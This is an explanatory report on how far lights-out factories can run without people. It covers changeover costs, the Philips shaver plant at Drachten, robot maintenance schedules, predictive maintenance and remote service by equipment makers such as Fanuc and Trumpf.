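The table gives the loss for a line that makes one part a minute.

| Batch size | Four-hour changeover | Ten-minute changeover |
|---|---|---|
| 240 parts | 50% | 4% |
| 1,000 parts | 19% | 1% |
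| 10,000 parts | 2.3% | 0.1% |

S includes the time the line spends waiting for a setter, which can be long in a plant that is empty at night. Suppose a batch of 240 parts runs from eight in the evening until midnight. The line then waits eight hours for the day crew, who need another four hours for the changeover. It produces nothing for 12 of the 16 hours, or 75% of the time.

If changeovers need people, each batch has to last as long as the unattended run. At one part a minute, that means 960 parts for a 16-hour night, 3,720 for a 62-hour weekend and 43,200 for a 30-day month. This gives dark plants a strong reason to make a few variants in large numbers.

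An unattended plant can make small batches, provided that somebody has already designed the fixture and written and tested the program for every part. Fanuc's Fuji factory of 1980 made 450 kinds of part in batches of five to 20. A machining cell can change over by taking in another pallet and calling up another program. If that takes two minutes and each part takes 20, the changeover for a batch of five takes up only 2% of the machine's time. A four-hour changeover would take up 71%.

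### Introducing a new product

For a new product, engineers have to design fixtures and robot hands, write programs, and test the whole line until it works. Much of the evidence on what this costs comes from *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), for which Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed senior staff at four robot makers, two research institutes and three large manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy.

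One robot maker said that integration, or fitting a robot into a production line, costs four to five times as much as the robot itself. A $50,000 robot would then cost $250,000 to $300,000 in all. That adds at most 30 cents to each product in a run of a million, but $25 to $30 in a run of 10,000. A manufacturer of power tools and appliances said that automation makes sense only for large numbers of items because it takes so long to integrate a line and bring it up to speed. Factory-in-a-Day, a European research project with Philips among its partners, also treated installation time and cost as the main obstacle to robots in smaller firms.

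Even a small change can be expensive. The appliance manufacturer said that companies often have to redesign a whole cell around new grippers to handle a new object. One of its camera systems broke down after minor changes to the parts. A carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that when it takes a line apart, scrapping all the robots is often cheaper than adapting them to another line.

Many companies hire outside firms to integrate their robots and have to call them back for later changes. An electronics manufacturer in the study saw this as a liability and took the work in-house. It was slow at first and made several mistakes, but considered the extra cost worthwhile because its own engineers learned to do the integration. In-house skill is especially useful in a lights-out factory, since the people who built the line can also change it.

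A good first piece can show that a new product's dimensions are right, but engineers also need to know how often the line will jam before they can leave it to run overnight. To be 95% confident that fewer than one part in 1,000 will cause a halt, they need to make about 3,000 parts in a row without a halt, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At one part a minute, this test takes 50 hours, and engineers must repeat at least some of it after any substantial change to the line.

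### Philips' shaver plant at Drachten

Philips' plant at Drachten is a standard example of a lights-out factory, described in popular accounts as having 128 robots and nine people. Markoff, who reported from Drachten in August 2012, also gave the number of robot arms as 128 but reported several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at Philips' sister plant in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled shavers by hand. His worker count is better evidence than the second-hand figure of nine, which may cover only the quality staff or a single line.

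One of the robot arms put three bends in each of two connector wires and slipped them into holes almost too small to see. Binne Visser, the engineer who managed the line, told Markoff, "With these machines, we can make any consumer device in the world."

That may be true of the robot arms, but the lines built from them are much less flexible. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a project summary from the European manufacturing research association, describes the Drachten lines as fully automated, fast and efficient, but each line makes only one to three very similar variants. The order of the steps cannot change, and the parts can differ only slightly in shape. The summary attributes these limits to the measures that made the process stable, so Philips appears to have achieved its reliability partly by giving up variety.

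*Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, an Automatyka Online article that comes from the robot supplier Omron, describes a Philips plant that makes about 600 products and whose product range changes almost daily. Thirteen lines assemble three-headed shavers, each with five to eight cells that staff can connect or disconnect. Cameras find loose parts on flexible feeders, so a new part does not necessarily need a new feeder. Philips planned to have more than 200 robots once all the lines were in place.

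These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Thirteen lines with up to three variants each could handle no more than 39 variants, but a shaver consists of three main modules, which Philips makes on separate lines. Nine versions of each module would allow 729 combinations, and colours or accessories could add more. Philips may therefore get its variety by combining the output of inflexible lines. Omron had a commercial reason to emphasise flexibility, while the project behind the EFFRA summary had a reason to emphasise inflexibility, because it needed a problem to solve.

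Bremer Werk für Montagesysteme, a specialist builder of assembly systems, supplied the equipment that Omron describes, but Philips also employs engineers on site to develop and change its lines. The Philips job posting *Product Industrialization Engineer Assembly* (2025) describes a site engineering team that develops assembly equipment and then hands it over to operations. The engineer has to work mostly on site. Another posting, *Manufacturing Engineer* (2026), covers bottlenecks, lasting fixes for technical problems, introducing new products, and training operators and maintenance staff.

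Operators are still there too. In November 2025 the employment agency Randstad advertised for process operators at Drachten to work in a five-shift system, which factories normally use to keep staff on site around the clock. The whole site had 1,400 workers in 2008, according to DutchNews' *Philips to reduce razor production*, and 1,700 in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia*. These totals include development staff and people who make other products, so we cannot tell from them how many people each shaver line needs. Philips planned to cut up to 400 of the jobs by the start of 2027 because it was moving baby bottles and other products elsewhere, but it kept the shavers at Drachten.

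### Whether improvement stops when line workers leave

The appliance manufacturer in the interview study also objected that "improvement in the factories stops with lights out factories," because line workers constantly suggest better ways to run a process. Similarly, one of the research institutes said that many of the most impressive robot systems it had seen were developed with help from factory workers.

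This evidence comes from interviews with a few senior people, and Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no line workers. They also did not compare how quickly factories improve with and without operators. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since Fanuc's engineers kept raising the capacity of its sheet metal factory over 22 years of rebuilding. But Fanuc has the designers of its robots close by, whereas a company that buys a finished line from an integrator may have nobody left who watches it closely enough to suggest a change.

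Data can replace some of that watching. Software like Xiaomi's can adjust a glue pump more often than a person would. The interviews suggest that most manufacturers were far from doing this in 2020. Many collected a lot of data but did not yet know what to do with it, although several used it for predictive maintenance.

Process tuning also works within limits that somebody has set. It can find a better pressure for the glue pump, but unless an AI system can redesign the product, a person has to ask whether the part needs glue at all. Tuning Tesla's mat-laying robot, for example, would not have shown that the car didn't need the mats. Sensors record only what an engineer chose to measure, while a worker may notice a new rattle or a box that is awkward to open.

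A plant can keep getting some of these suggestions without keeping an operator at every machine. The electronics manufacturer in the study put robotics engineers in a workshop on the factory floor, where they collected ideas from across the company, including line workers. The engineers tried out each idea and had to show that it would pay before it went onto a line. In a dark plant, the ideas would have to come mainly from technicians and engineers, who see the line less often, and perhaps mostly when it has stopped.

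### Robots that people teach

A conventional robot follows a program of positions and movements, so a new product usually means a new program. Four of the organisations in the interview study wanted to "program the task" instead. In one approach, a person demonstrates a job by guiding the robot or controlling it remotely. Software records the movements and is meant to adapt them when a part is in a different position.

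The European project HARTU, which ran from January 2023 to December 2025 with a budget of €5.9 million, chose Philips shavers as one of its test cases. DFKI, a German AI research centre, worked on robots that learn assembly skills from human demonstrations, including both the path of the arm and the forces that arise when parts touch. The proposed test pieces were a pop-up trimmer and a drive train, whose parts vary more in shape and order of assembly than the existing lines can handle.

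HARTU's published results are less specific than its aims. EFFRA's *Smart Tech, Human Touch* (2025) reports that the project validated its research in five industrial settings and developed grippers that need "minimal setup time". It gives neither a setup time nor a success rate, so readers cannot calculate how much smaller Philips' batches could become.

*Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (Kaarlela, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes apart electric-car batteries. An operator dismantles an unfamiliar type of battery by remote control, and the system stores the sequence so the robot can repeat it alone. If a screw is corroded or the software's confidence is too low, the operator takes over again. The skilled person can therefore be off site, but still has to be available.

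The robot's software finds 96.5% of the connectors, and 98.1% of the objects it identifies as connectors are connectors. If a battery had 20 connectors and the misses were independent, the software would find all of them in only 49% of batteries. It does worse with wires, finding 82% of the wire area in its images. These figures measure only the robot's vision. Kaarlela and colleagues do not report how often the robot completes a battery or how long it takes to teach the robot a new type.

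The Korean soldering robot, which also uses learned control, failed in only two of its 324 operations, but that was about one failure every two and a half hours. A learned program could therefore make a changeover quicker, but the line might then run unattended for less time than it would with a conventional program that engineers have refined for months.

Faster teaching also shortens only part of a changeover. If programming takes one hour of a four-hour changeover, eliminating it would still leave three hours of other work. For a batch of 240 one-minute parts, the changeover would then take up 43% of the total time instead of 50%. The carmaker in the interview study had tried some easy-to-program robots and said they had not made integration faster, because the arms were not robust enough for a car plant.

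## Who maintains and repairs the machines

A plant can schedule a changeover for a weekday morning, when its setters are at work, but a breakdown can happen at any time, and the line may then stand idle until someone finds and repairs the fault. Software can now do much of the diagnosis, but people still do nearly all of the repairs.

### One fault from alarm to restart

Suppose a gearbox wears out in the wrist of a welding robot, so the arm starts to vibrate and the welds land slightly off target. The table shows what happens from then until the robot is welding again.

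| Step | What has to happen | Who or what usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the vibration or the stray welds | Sensors and software, or a person who hears or sees it |
| Isolation | Stop the robot and lock off its power | Software stops the robot; a person locks off the power |
| Diagnosis | Trace the vibration to the gearbox and rule out a loose bolt or a bad motor | Software suggests a cause; a technician confirms it |
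| Access | Enter the cell, support the arm, remove the welding tool and covers | A person |
| Replacement | Take out the old gearbox, fit and grease the new one | A person |
| Recalibration | Make the positions in the program match the arm's real positions again | Software calculates the correction; a person runs the procedure |
| Test | Run the program slowly, then at full speed, and check the welds | The robot runs and instruments can measure; a person supervises |

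The physical steps are dangerous as well as awkward. The operator's manual for Fanuc's M-710iC robot arm tells technicians to turn off and lock the power supply, whenever possible, before entering the robot's reach. Even then, the input side of the controller still carries a lethal voltage. If technicians remove a motor or brake without supporting the arm, the arm falls.

A technician sometimes needs the power on, for example to check how a joint moves. The manual then requires the person inside the cell to have sole control of the robot and to cut off every remote signal that could move it. A specialist in another city can advise by phone but must not be able to move the arm.

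Software has advanced furthest in diagnosis. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could answer maintenance questions about a driverless factory vehicle and the separate software that directs it. If the vehicle stops, the cause may be a setting in that software, so a technician may have to search the manuals for both, which total about 600 pages. Each of the 30 test questions required information from both manuals. For example, one question was which port a set of extra laser sensors plugs into and which software setting handles their data.

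All three models in the test scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports an answer. These scores are limited evidence that the answers were correct, because software assigned them without any reference answers, and an answer can fit the retrieved passage and still be wrong for the machine. The test also did not include a repair. Even with a perfect answer, someone still has to do the physical work, such as finding a port and plugging in a cable.

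### What a robot needs over its working life

Robot makers usually set service intervals in hours of operation. Fanuc bases its schedule on 3,840 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts a day for 240 days. A robot that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so it needs servicing 2.3 times as often.

The table compares this schedule with Yaskawa's schedule for its MH180 robot and with Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* for a parallel-arm robot, which moves its tool with several light arms joined at the tip.

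| Job | Robot maker | Interval in hours | Days of nonstop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the controller's ventilation; check for damage and water | Fanuc | 960 | 40 |
| Check moving cables, tighten bolts, grease the last wrist joint | Fanuc | 3,840 | 160 |
| Replace the batteries in the arm | Fanuc | 5,760 | 240 |
| Top up the grease | Yaskawa | 6,000 | 250 |
| Replace the grease in the gearboxes | Fanuc | 11,520 | 480 |
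| Replace the grease | Yaskawa | 12,000 | 500 |
| Replace the arm's cables and the controller's batteries | Fanuc | 15,360 | 640 |
| Replace the main gearboxes and motors | Schneider Electric | 20,000 | 833 |
| Replace the batteries, unless an alarm comes first | Yaskawa | 36,000 | 1,500 |

Batteries preserve a robot's record of its joint positions. If they run flat, the robot loses its reference position and someone has to recalibrate it. DENSO Robotics' *Interval and Purposes* requires new batteries every two years and says that only a trained worker should do maintenance.

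The schedule allows a 30-day unattended run. After a Fanuc robot's first checks, the shortest interval in the table is 960 hours, or 40 days, so a crew could service every robot in the plant during one planned stop before the run. If the 960-hour check took an hour per robot, a plant with 100 robots would need 12 or 13 people for an eight-hour day.

Two other items in Fanuc's manual are harder to reconcile with a 30-day run. The first is a visual check before each day's operation, along with further checks as necessary, including for oil seeping from the joints, unusual noises from the arm, and a tool that sags by more than half a millimetre when the motors lose power. Sensors could take over some of these checks. The second is an optional unit that adds oil to the compressed air for the robot's tools. Its oil lasts only about 10 to 20 days, so a plant that uses it would need a larger oil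 supply or someone to refill it during the run.

Some plants buy routine servicing from the robot maker. Under Mitsubishi Electric's *Robot Periodic Maintenance Specification* (2023), the company's engineers come to the plant, and the price includes batteries, grease and a filter for the controller's fan, but not repairs. If the engineers notice a fault, they record it and send a separate quotation. Fanuc tells owners to contact its local representative about replacing the cables inside the arm, so even a plant with its own technicians may need outside help for that job.

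### How much human work is left

In *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, Nieves (2026) argues that even highly automated plants need people to program, calibrate and troubleshoot them. Nieves, who runs a robotics company, does not say how many people or hours this work takes. Accounts of the dark factories at Fanuc, Xiaomi and Shenyang Machine Tool also omit the number of maintenance technicians and the maintenance hours per robot.

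The closest available ratios count all employees, not just maintenance staff. Reported figures give 19 robots per employee at Xiaomi's car body shop and 14 at Philips' shaver plant, though the Philips headcount is doubtful.

A rough estimate is still possible for a line that runs all year and has 100 stations with one robot each. At their most favourable, Formic's robot reliability figures imply one failure per station every 20,000 hours. The other numbers in the table are assumptions.

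| Work | Assumption | Hours of labour a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled servicing | 20 hours per robot | 2,000 |
| Repairs | 44 failures, each taking two people four hours | 350 |
| Minor stoppages | One per station every 1,000 hours, ten minutes each | 146 |
| Total | | About 2,500 |

If a technician works 2,000 hours a year, the repair work requires 1.25 technicians, or one for every 80 robots. But faults can happen at any hour, and keeping one technician on site day and night takes 4.4 employees, who would spend only 29% of their time on repairs. The number of technicians therefore depends more on how long the owner is willing to wait for a repair than on how much repair work there is. An owner who leaves the floor unstaffed at night could save about three salaries if the line can clear most of its minor stoppages by itself.

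Minor stoppages could also change the estimate more than anything else in the table. At Ford's Dagenham engine plant, even after a generous allowance for false records, each machine stopped about once every seven and a half hours. At that rate, the 100 stations would stop almost 117,000 times a year. If each restart took ten minutes, the work would occupy nearly ten people full time.

Kim and colleagues report that one operator on the Korean motor line used to spend about 319 seconds on each motor, 163 on soldering and the rest on a dipping machine for circuit boards and on quality checks. The robot took over the soldering, so it could save at most 51% of the operator's time. It saves less than that because the operator now also has to load and unload the robot and restart it after a fault.

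Much larger cuts are possible on some lines. Vision Systems Design's *Chinese manufacturing company replaces 90% of employees with robots* relays a report that the electronics processor Everwin went from about 650 employees to 60, and expected to reach 20, while its output almost tripled. Output per employee would have risen about 30-fold. The article describes most of the remaining 60 as engineers and accountants who oversee the lines, so either a fairly small group of engineers repaired the robots or another company did.

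*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises two studies of how robots affect overall employment, which differ on manufacturing. In one, each additional robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but total local employment did not fall because service jobs increased. In the other, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that cheaper robots increased employment because the industries that bought them became more productive and expanded. Neither result shows whether plants hired more maintenance technicians.

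Injury data are indirect evidence that technicians stay in plants that adopt robots. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites a study of Norwegian manufacturing by Umblijs and Østbakken, who found that sick leave rose when plants adopted robots and that the injuries were mainly among technical maintenance staff. Studies in the United States, Germany and Italy found that robots reduced injuries or accidents at work. These findings can both be true if robots keep most workers away from dangerous machinery but technicians still have to approach it to make repairs.

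### Predicting faults before they stop the line

Predictive maintenance aims to let a plant schedule a repair for a convenient day instead of making it on the night a machine fails. Sensors record signals such as vibration, temperature and pressure. A model uses these signals to estimate how long the machine will run before it fails, or the chance that it will fail within a set period, such as 30 days.

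Predictive maintenance models are trained on examples of failure, which are scarce because companies rarely let expensive equipment run until it breaks, as Zheng, Paiva and Gurciullo (2020) explain in *Advancing from Predictive Maintenance to Intelligent Maintenance with AI and IIoT*. Maintenance records are also often inaccurate, and technicians may replace several parts at once while they have the chance, so the record doesn't show which part was failing.

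Zheng and colleagues at an ExxonMobil research company demonstrated their own failure-prediction model on simulated jet engines. The model gave a high probability of failure as engines entered their last 30 days, while a more standard model warned too early for several engines. The simulation provided the exact time of failure for every engine, and few factories have failure records that good.

A fault-prediction model can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, and reducing one error usually increases the other. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) shows this with a model called PREVENT, tested on a ship system from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri and on public data from a milling machine. PREVENT raises an alarm when a reading is abnormal enough to cross a threshold. It failed to predict some of the eight faults the company had supplied when the threshold was high, and raised too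 many false alarms when it was low. Someone had to find the middle range of thresholds that worked well for the ship system.

Newer systems use language models to interpret condition-monitoring signals. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests, most of them on healthy signals. The paper describes a 5% false-alarm rate as significantly better than that of existing systems, but notes that direct comparison is difficult. Twenty tests are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

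Whether 5% is good enough depends on what each error costs. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) assumes $25,000 for a missed failure of a computer-controlled machine tool and $500 for a false alarm. At those costs, it pays to send a technician whenever the chance of failure is above 2% ($500 divided by $25,000), even though technicians could find nothing wrong on as many as 49 visits in 50.

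Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and ten of them will fail in the next month at a cost of $25,000 each. A model that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines raises about 58 alarms, 50 of them false. If each alarm leads to a $500 visit, the company pays about $79,000 for the visits and the two missed failures, compared with $250,000 for ten failures without the model. The model saves about $171,000 even though most of its alarms are false.

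Predictive maintenance does not necessarily save labour. Technicians used to make ten emergency repairs a month, and now make two plus 58 other visits. Those visits can wait for the day shift, so predictive maintenance suits a plant that is empty at night. But if every alarm stopped the line, the predictive model would interrupt production about twice a day.

An empty plant also has reason to accept more false alarms than a staffed one. Zheng and colleagues cite an industry estimate that unplanned downtime costs $10,000 to $250,000 an hour. If a fault waits eight hours for the day crew, the wait alone costs at least $80,000. A $500 technician visit is then worthwhile even if the machine has only about a 0.6% chance of failing.

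This evidence comes from simulations, prototypes and selected faults, so it cannot show how much downtime predictive maintenance prevents in a working factory. A better test would randomly assign similar machines to predictive or scheduled maintenance for a year or more. It would need to measure breakdowns, technicians' hours and the number of usable parts discarded.

### Robots that service other machines

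Machines already do some of their own upkeep. Machine tools exchange worn drills, Fanuc's newest sheet metal line cleans its own bending dies, and robots make the inspection rounds at Ansteel's ore plant. The Korean soldering robot cleans its soldering tip in every production cycle, but Kim and colleagues' 99.4% success rate covers inserting and soldering the cables, not cleaning the tip.

In most of these jobs, the robot does the same thing in the same place many times a day, so engineers can design the line to include the job and refine it until it works. But a robot may need a new gearbox only once in several years, and a plant has many other parts that fail just as rarely. Kim and colleagues recorded 185 demonstrations in less than 20 minutes to teach their robot to insert a cable, which was worthwhile for a job the robot would do hundreds of times. The same effort for each of 100 rare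 repairs would take more than 30 hours, and somebody would have to dismantle working machines to record the demonstrations.

A repair consists of many steps that all have to succeed. If replacing a gearbox took 30 movements and a robot succeeded at each one 98% of the time, it would complete the job in about 55% of attempts. Xiaomi's humanoid reached 98% at a single nut-loading station. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes would do better, but worn machines have seized bolts and broken connectors, which a robot trained on new machines may not recognise.

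Remote control could help with these cases. The battery-dismantling robot described by Kaarlela and colleagues hands control to a remote operator when it encounters a corroded screw. A technician could repair a machine remotely too, but the plant would need a robot that can reach the broken part, with the right tools already in its rack, and someone to maintain that robot.

Engineers can make the physical work of repair easier by designing machines in modules. Robots already change their own hands, because both halves of the coupling are designed for it. If a whole wrist came off as easily, another robot might replace it during the night, and a technician could repair the broken one on a workbench the next day. The plant would still need the technician, as well as a stock of spare wrists, but the repair would no longer hold up production.

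### China's maintenance technicians

China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to CNA's *As China exports more robots and AI*, which cites the International Federation of Robotics. If each robot needed new batteries every two years, technicians would have to service about 400 of that year's robots every day, in addition to those installed in other years.

Some people who look after machines used to do the work those machines took over. *China's robots move from stage to shop floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a steel-structure plant where robots now weld at height, remove rust and move heavy material, while workers oversee the equipment and check quality. Overseeing a robot takes less training than repairing one, and the article does not mention who does the repairs.

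Sixth Tone's *In China's Factory Belt, Workers Race to Survive the Robot Era* describes the repair trade in Foshan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province. Chen Zhen, a 38-year-old electrical engineer, works for a company that runs and maintains robot lines for manufacturers. After taking a course the previous year, he can manage whole robot installations, which used to require specialists. He once had to troubleshoot on site, but now he tests changes in a computer simulation.

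Chen, an engineer who sees many lines, says the workforce on a line "always shrinks by about 15%" after automation. This is one person's estimate, but if it is right, a line with 100 workers would keep 85, far more than a lights-out factory would have. Manufacturers send workers to his company for retraining, and some return to new jobs.

Guangdong has promised 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) over three years for retraining, and has a target of 3 million industrial workers. If both figures refer to the same plan, that is about 1,700 yuan ($230) per worker, which might pay for a short course but would buy little equipment. Lao Youqian, an instructor at a private training centre in Foshan, says that adding collaborative robots or AI cameras can cost a centre more than a million yuan, which is the full allowance for about 600 workers.

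The places that teach these skills are small. Lao's centre has trained just over 1,000 people in robotics since 2015. Shunde Polytechnic University, also in Foshan, has 11 robot systems in its training lab and about 20 full-time staff, most of whom have other duties. Lao says workers sent by their employers often treat the course as a formality. The centre's principal finds that people who choose it for their careers make much more progress. One of them, Jiang Jing, paid for his own training, rose from assembly worker to technical manager and now teaches part time at the centre.

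Sixth Tone reports that factories are struggling to find workers and increasingly need people who can maintain automated systems, but it does not estimate the shortage of technicians. Li Xiaoling, an instructor at a training company in Hangzhou, says that employers used to accept a technical diploma for maintenance jobs but now consistently ask for a college degree. The degree requirement makes it harder for assembly workers to move into the jobs that automation creates.

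Small manufacturers find it hardest to train their own technicians. Each worker usually runs one station, so production suffers when someone is away on a course. They may also have too little work for a full-time technician. At one technician for every 80 robots, a plant with 20 robots would need about ten hours of maintenance a week. A company like Chen's can share one engineer among several such plants, but each plant may then have to wait for the engineer when something breaks.

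## How repair knowledge moves to equipment makers' remote service centres

Engineers at a service company like Chen Zhen's see faults from several factories, so they get more practice than a technician who works in only one. Equipment makers can gain this experience on a much larger scale because the machines they sell can send data back to them. Their specialists monitor, diagnose and sometimes correct customers' machines from an office called a remote service centre. They can take over much of the diagnosis, but somebody near the machine still has to replace worn parts.

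### Fanuc's Zero Down Time at General Motors

General Motors (GM) had more than 35,000 robots worldwide, 95% of them from Fanuc, according to the trade magazine Efficient Plant. GM developed a monitoring service called Zero Down Time (ZDT) with Fanuc and the network equipment company Cisco. Machinery's *Fanuc Zero Down Time project cuts unplanned stoppages* describes a 12-month pilot on paint robots at a GM assembly plant.

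In Smart Manufacturing's *FANUC Launches Industry 4.0‑Ready Predictive Maintenance Software for Robotics*, Joe Gazzarato, ZDT's engineering director at Fanuc America, explained how the service works. Each robot sends messages about its condition to a data collector, a program on a computer inside the customer's plant. The collector encrypts the messages and passes them to Fanuc's data centre. A robot sends less than 500 megabytes a year, or about 1.4 megabytes a day, so the plant doesn't need a fast connection.

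At the data centre, Fanuc's software checks for signs of trouble, such as a gearbox or motor behaving abnormally. The engineers who write this software also develop the robots' controllers. When the software finds a problem, it emails the customer and Fanuc's service team. A Fanuc technician then phones the plant to explain what the alert means, how to confirm it and how to fix the fault, and can arrange to send parts or support to the site.

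Fanuc might, for example, spot abnormal readings from a worn wrist gearbox before the welds go off target. Someone at the plant would confirm the fault, and a local technician or a visiting engineer would replace the gearbox during a planned stop. Camillo's *The Power of Predictive Maintenance* (2022) quotes a Fanuc account manager, John Tuohy, as saying that the company used to give customers a few weeks' notice of such work and now gives up to six months.

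ZDT only reads data. Gazzarato said Fanuc cannot change anything on the robots, and the customer's firewall can block the collector. The service also records every change to a robot's program or settings, with the time and the original value. Without this record, a technician who finds a robot running slowly has to ask colleagues what they changed, and Gazzarato said they usually say nobody touched it.

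The plant also keeps fewer spare parts. In IndustryWeek's *GM Cuts Down Time with 7,500 Connected Robots* (2017), GM's automation director, Mark Franks, said that monitoring lets the company order parts as they wear out instead of storing them at the factory. This saves money as long as the software gives enough warning. If a robot fails without warning, the plant may have to wait for a part it used to keep in stock.

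Fanuc America launched ZDT in 2015 and opened it to customers outside the car industry in 2018. Fanuc America's *ZDT (Zero Down Time)* gives the latest figures. All the numbers in the table are claims by Fanuc or GM.

| Date | Robots connected | Claimed result so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of ZDT | 500, at ten sites | None given | Smart Manufacturing |
| April 2017 | About 7,500, at GM alone | 100 potential failures avoided in two years | IndustryWeek |
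| March 2018 | More than 16,000 | More than 1,300 hours of stoppages and $40 million saved | Fanuc America |
| June 2022 | About 30,000 | None given | Camillo |
| December 2025 | More than 35,000 | More than 2,000 cases of unplanned downtime prevented | Fanuc America |

The 1,300 hours of downtime saved average only about five minutes for each of the 16,000 robots, although one stopped robot can hold up a whole line. The claimed saving of $40 million is about $500 per minute of downtime. The head of Fanuc America told Machinery that downtime can cost more than $20,000 a minute, but that must be an extreme case, since 1,300 hours at that rate would cost over $1.5 billion.

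If an average of 20,000 robots were connected over ten years, 2,000 prevented cases would be one a year for every 100 robots. Tuohy gives the robots' mean time between failures as 100,000 hours. At Fanuc's standard 3,840 hours a year, 100 robots would fail about four times a year, so the prevented cases would equal roughly a quarter of the expected failures. Nobody can check the count directly, because a part that a technician replaces early might have lasted for years.

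### Trumpf's remote night shift

The German company Trumpf makes laser machines that cut sheet metal, and many of its customers leave them running overnight. Specialists in Neukirch, Germany, watch these machines through cameras and, unlike Fanuc's technicians, can operate them remotely. According to Trumpf's *Remote Operation Support*, the customer has to buy the cameras and lighting and sign a service agreement. Trumpf offers the service for only one model of laser machine and for its storage system.

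In November 2024 Trumpf extended the service to the United States, where part of the night shift falls during the German morning. It estimated that its specialists could restart a stopped machine in less than 15 minutes on average (Trumpf, 2024).

bbr's *When the machine not only produces, but also thinks* (2026) describes a typical case. Ten minutes into the night shift, a cut part tilts and the machine stops. If nobody notices until morning, an eight-hour shift loses seven hours and 50 minutes to a fault that needed no new parts. Tobias Spriegel, a Trumpf manager, estimated that remote support can raise output on the night shift by 80% to 90%. That is possible only for machines that used to stand idle for at least 44% of the night, because no machine can produce more than it would without stopping.

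Spriegel also told bbr that Trumpf had remotely resolved about 90% of the faults that stopped unmanned night shifts. Like automatic recovery, remote restarts lengthen the time between visits, but the night's production still depends on a skilled person in another country.

For other faults, the customer's own employees make the repair using Trumpf's instructions. Hönl's *Remote, smart und proactive* describes a technician who selects a fault in Trumpf's app and gets illustrated steps, such as removing a cover and testing a switch. If that fails, a specialist can guide the technician live. At Trumpf's 2026 trade show, software traced a squeak in a laser machine to a loose screw, which any operator could tighten with a torque wrench and the app. But bbr also reports that judging a machine's condition remotely still takes highly experienced specialists.

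Makers' claims about remote repair vary widely. The lowest figure in the table comes from *Holistically digitized processes and optimal service* by DMG MORI, a German-Japanese maker of machine tools. bbr's *Machine diagnostics reduce downtimes in production* gives another figure for Trumpf.

| Maker | Claimed share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| DMG MORI | Up to 30% | Unexpected service cases DMG MORI solved online |
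| Trumpf | More than 50% | Stoppages of its automated laser machine that Trumpf could resolve remotely in 2024 |
| Trumpf | About 70% | Issues solved without a site visit, according to Hönl |
| Trumpf | 75% | Cases customers solved with guides or remote help, if the machine was online, according to bbr |
| Trumpf | About 90% | Faults on unmanned night shifts resolved entirely remotely, according to bbr |

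These figures count different kinds of fault, so they do not show that Trumpf is three times as good at remote repair as DMG MORI. A tilted part may need only a restart, while a broken spindle needs a mechanic. The figures for issues solved "without a site visit" also include repairs by people who were already at the plant, so a plant with no technicians could not expect the same rate. Trumpf still has more than 2,000 service technicians worldwide, according to Machinery Market.

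### Why expertise gathers at the maker

Suppose a plant has 2,000 stoppages a month and its machines clear 99% of them. That leaves 20 for people to deal with, or two each if ten technicians share them equally. An equipment maker that serves 500 such plants sees 10,000 a month.

The difference in experience between an equipment maker and a plant's technicians is greatest for rare faults. If a fault occurs once in ten years at each plant, a technician who stays for 40 years might see it four times. A maker serving 500 such plants would see it 50 times a year on average. It can compare those cases, find out which repair lasted, and write instructions for the next plant. Its designers can also change the part, which a plant's technicians usually cannot do.

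A maker also needs far fewer people. Keeping one technician on site day and night takes about 4.4 employees, so 500 plants need about 2,200. The maker receives about 14 of the 10,000 cases an hour. If each takes an hour and they arrive at random, 23 specialists on duty would be enough about 99% of the time. Covering those 23 positions around the clock takes about 100 employees, each of whom would handle 100 cases a month, 50 times as many as a plant technician.

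However, the maker's specialists cannot resolve every case remotely. If 10% need someone on site, each plant still has two such cases a month. Its ten technicians would then each handle about one every five months, which gives them little practice for the cases only they can handle.

Pooling also works best when the plants use similar machines. A production line often combines equipment from several makers, each of which sees only its own part. ZDT was built around Fanuc robots, although customers can use it to track some attached equipment, such as the cables and air hoses on an arm. Formic's survey figures suggest that most failures start outside the robot. A fault between one maker's robot and another's conveyor may still need someone at the plant who understands both.

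### Service contracts, software locks and training

Service contracts give plants another reason to leave repairs to the maker. DMG MORI offers five years of cover at a fixed price, including repairs, spare parts, crash damage and remote service. Once a plant has paid for this, it saves little by training its own staff to do the same repairs. Trumpf goes further with a contract under which the customer pays for each part the machine makes. bbr's *Pay per part* reports that Trumpf then plans and controls production remotely and handles programming and maintenance, even though the machine is in the customer's plant.

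Makers can also use software locks, which block certain functions until someone enters a code or connects an approved program. Thomasnet's *Makino ProVis Remote Diagnostic Technology Maximizes Machine Uptime* describes how specialists at the machine-tool maker Makino view a customer's screen, tell the technician on site what to do, or enter "proprietary codes" themselves. A customer without those codes has to call Makino for any function the codes unlock, however skilled the technician on site is.

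A maker that withholds manuals or the meaning of fault codes has the same power over its customers. Some makers now share more of this information. In Fraunhofer IPK's *System Solutions instead of Individual Products*, a company representative says that DMG MORI's online portal gives users repair instructions based on error codes, much as Trumpf's app does. These instructions can make a plant less dependent on the maker for common faults. But the plant gets them through the maker's software, so it could lose them if it loses access and has not kept copies.

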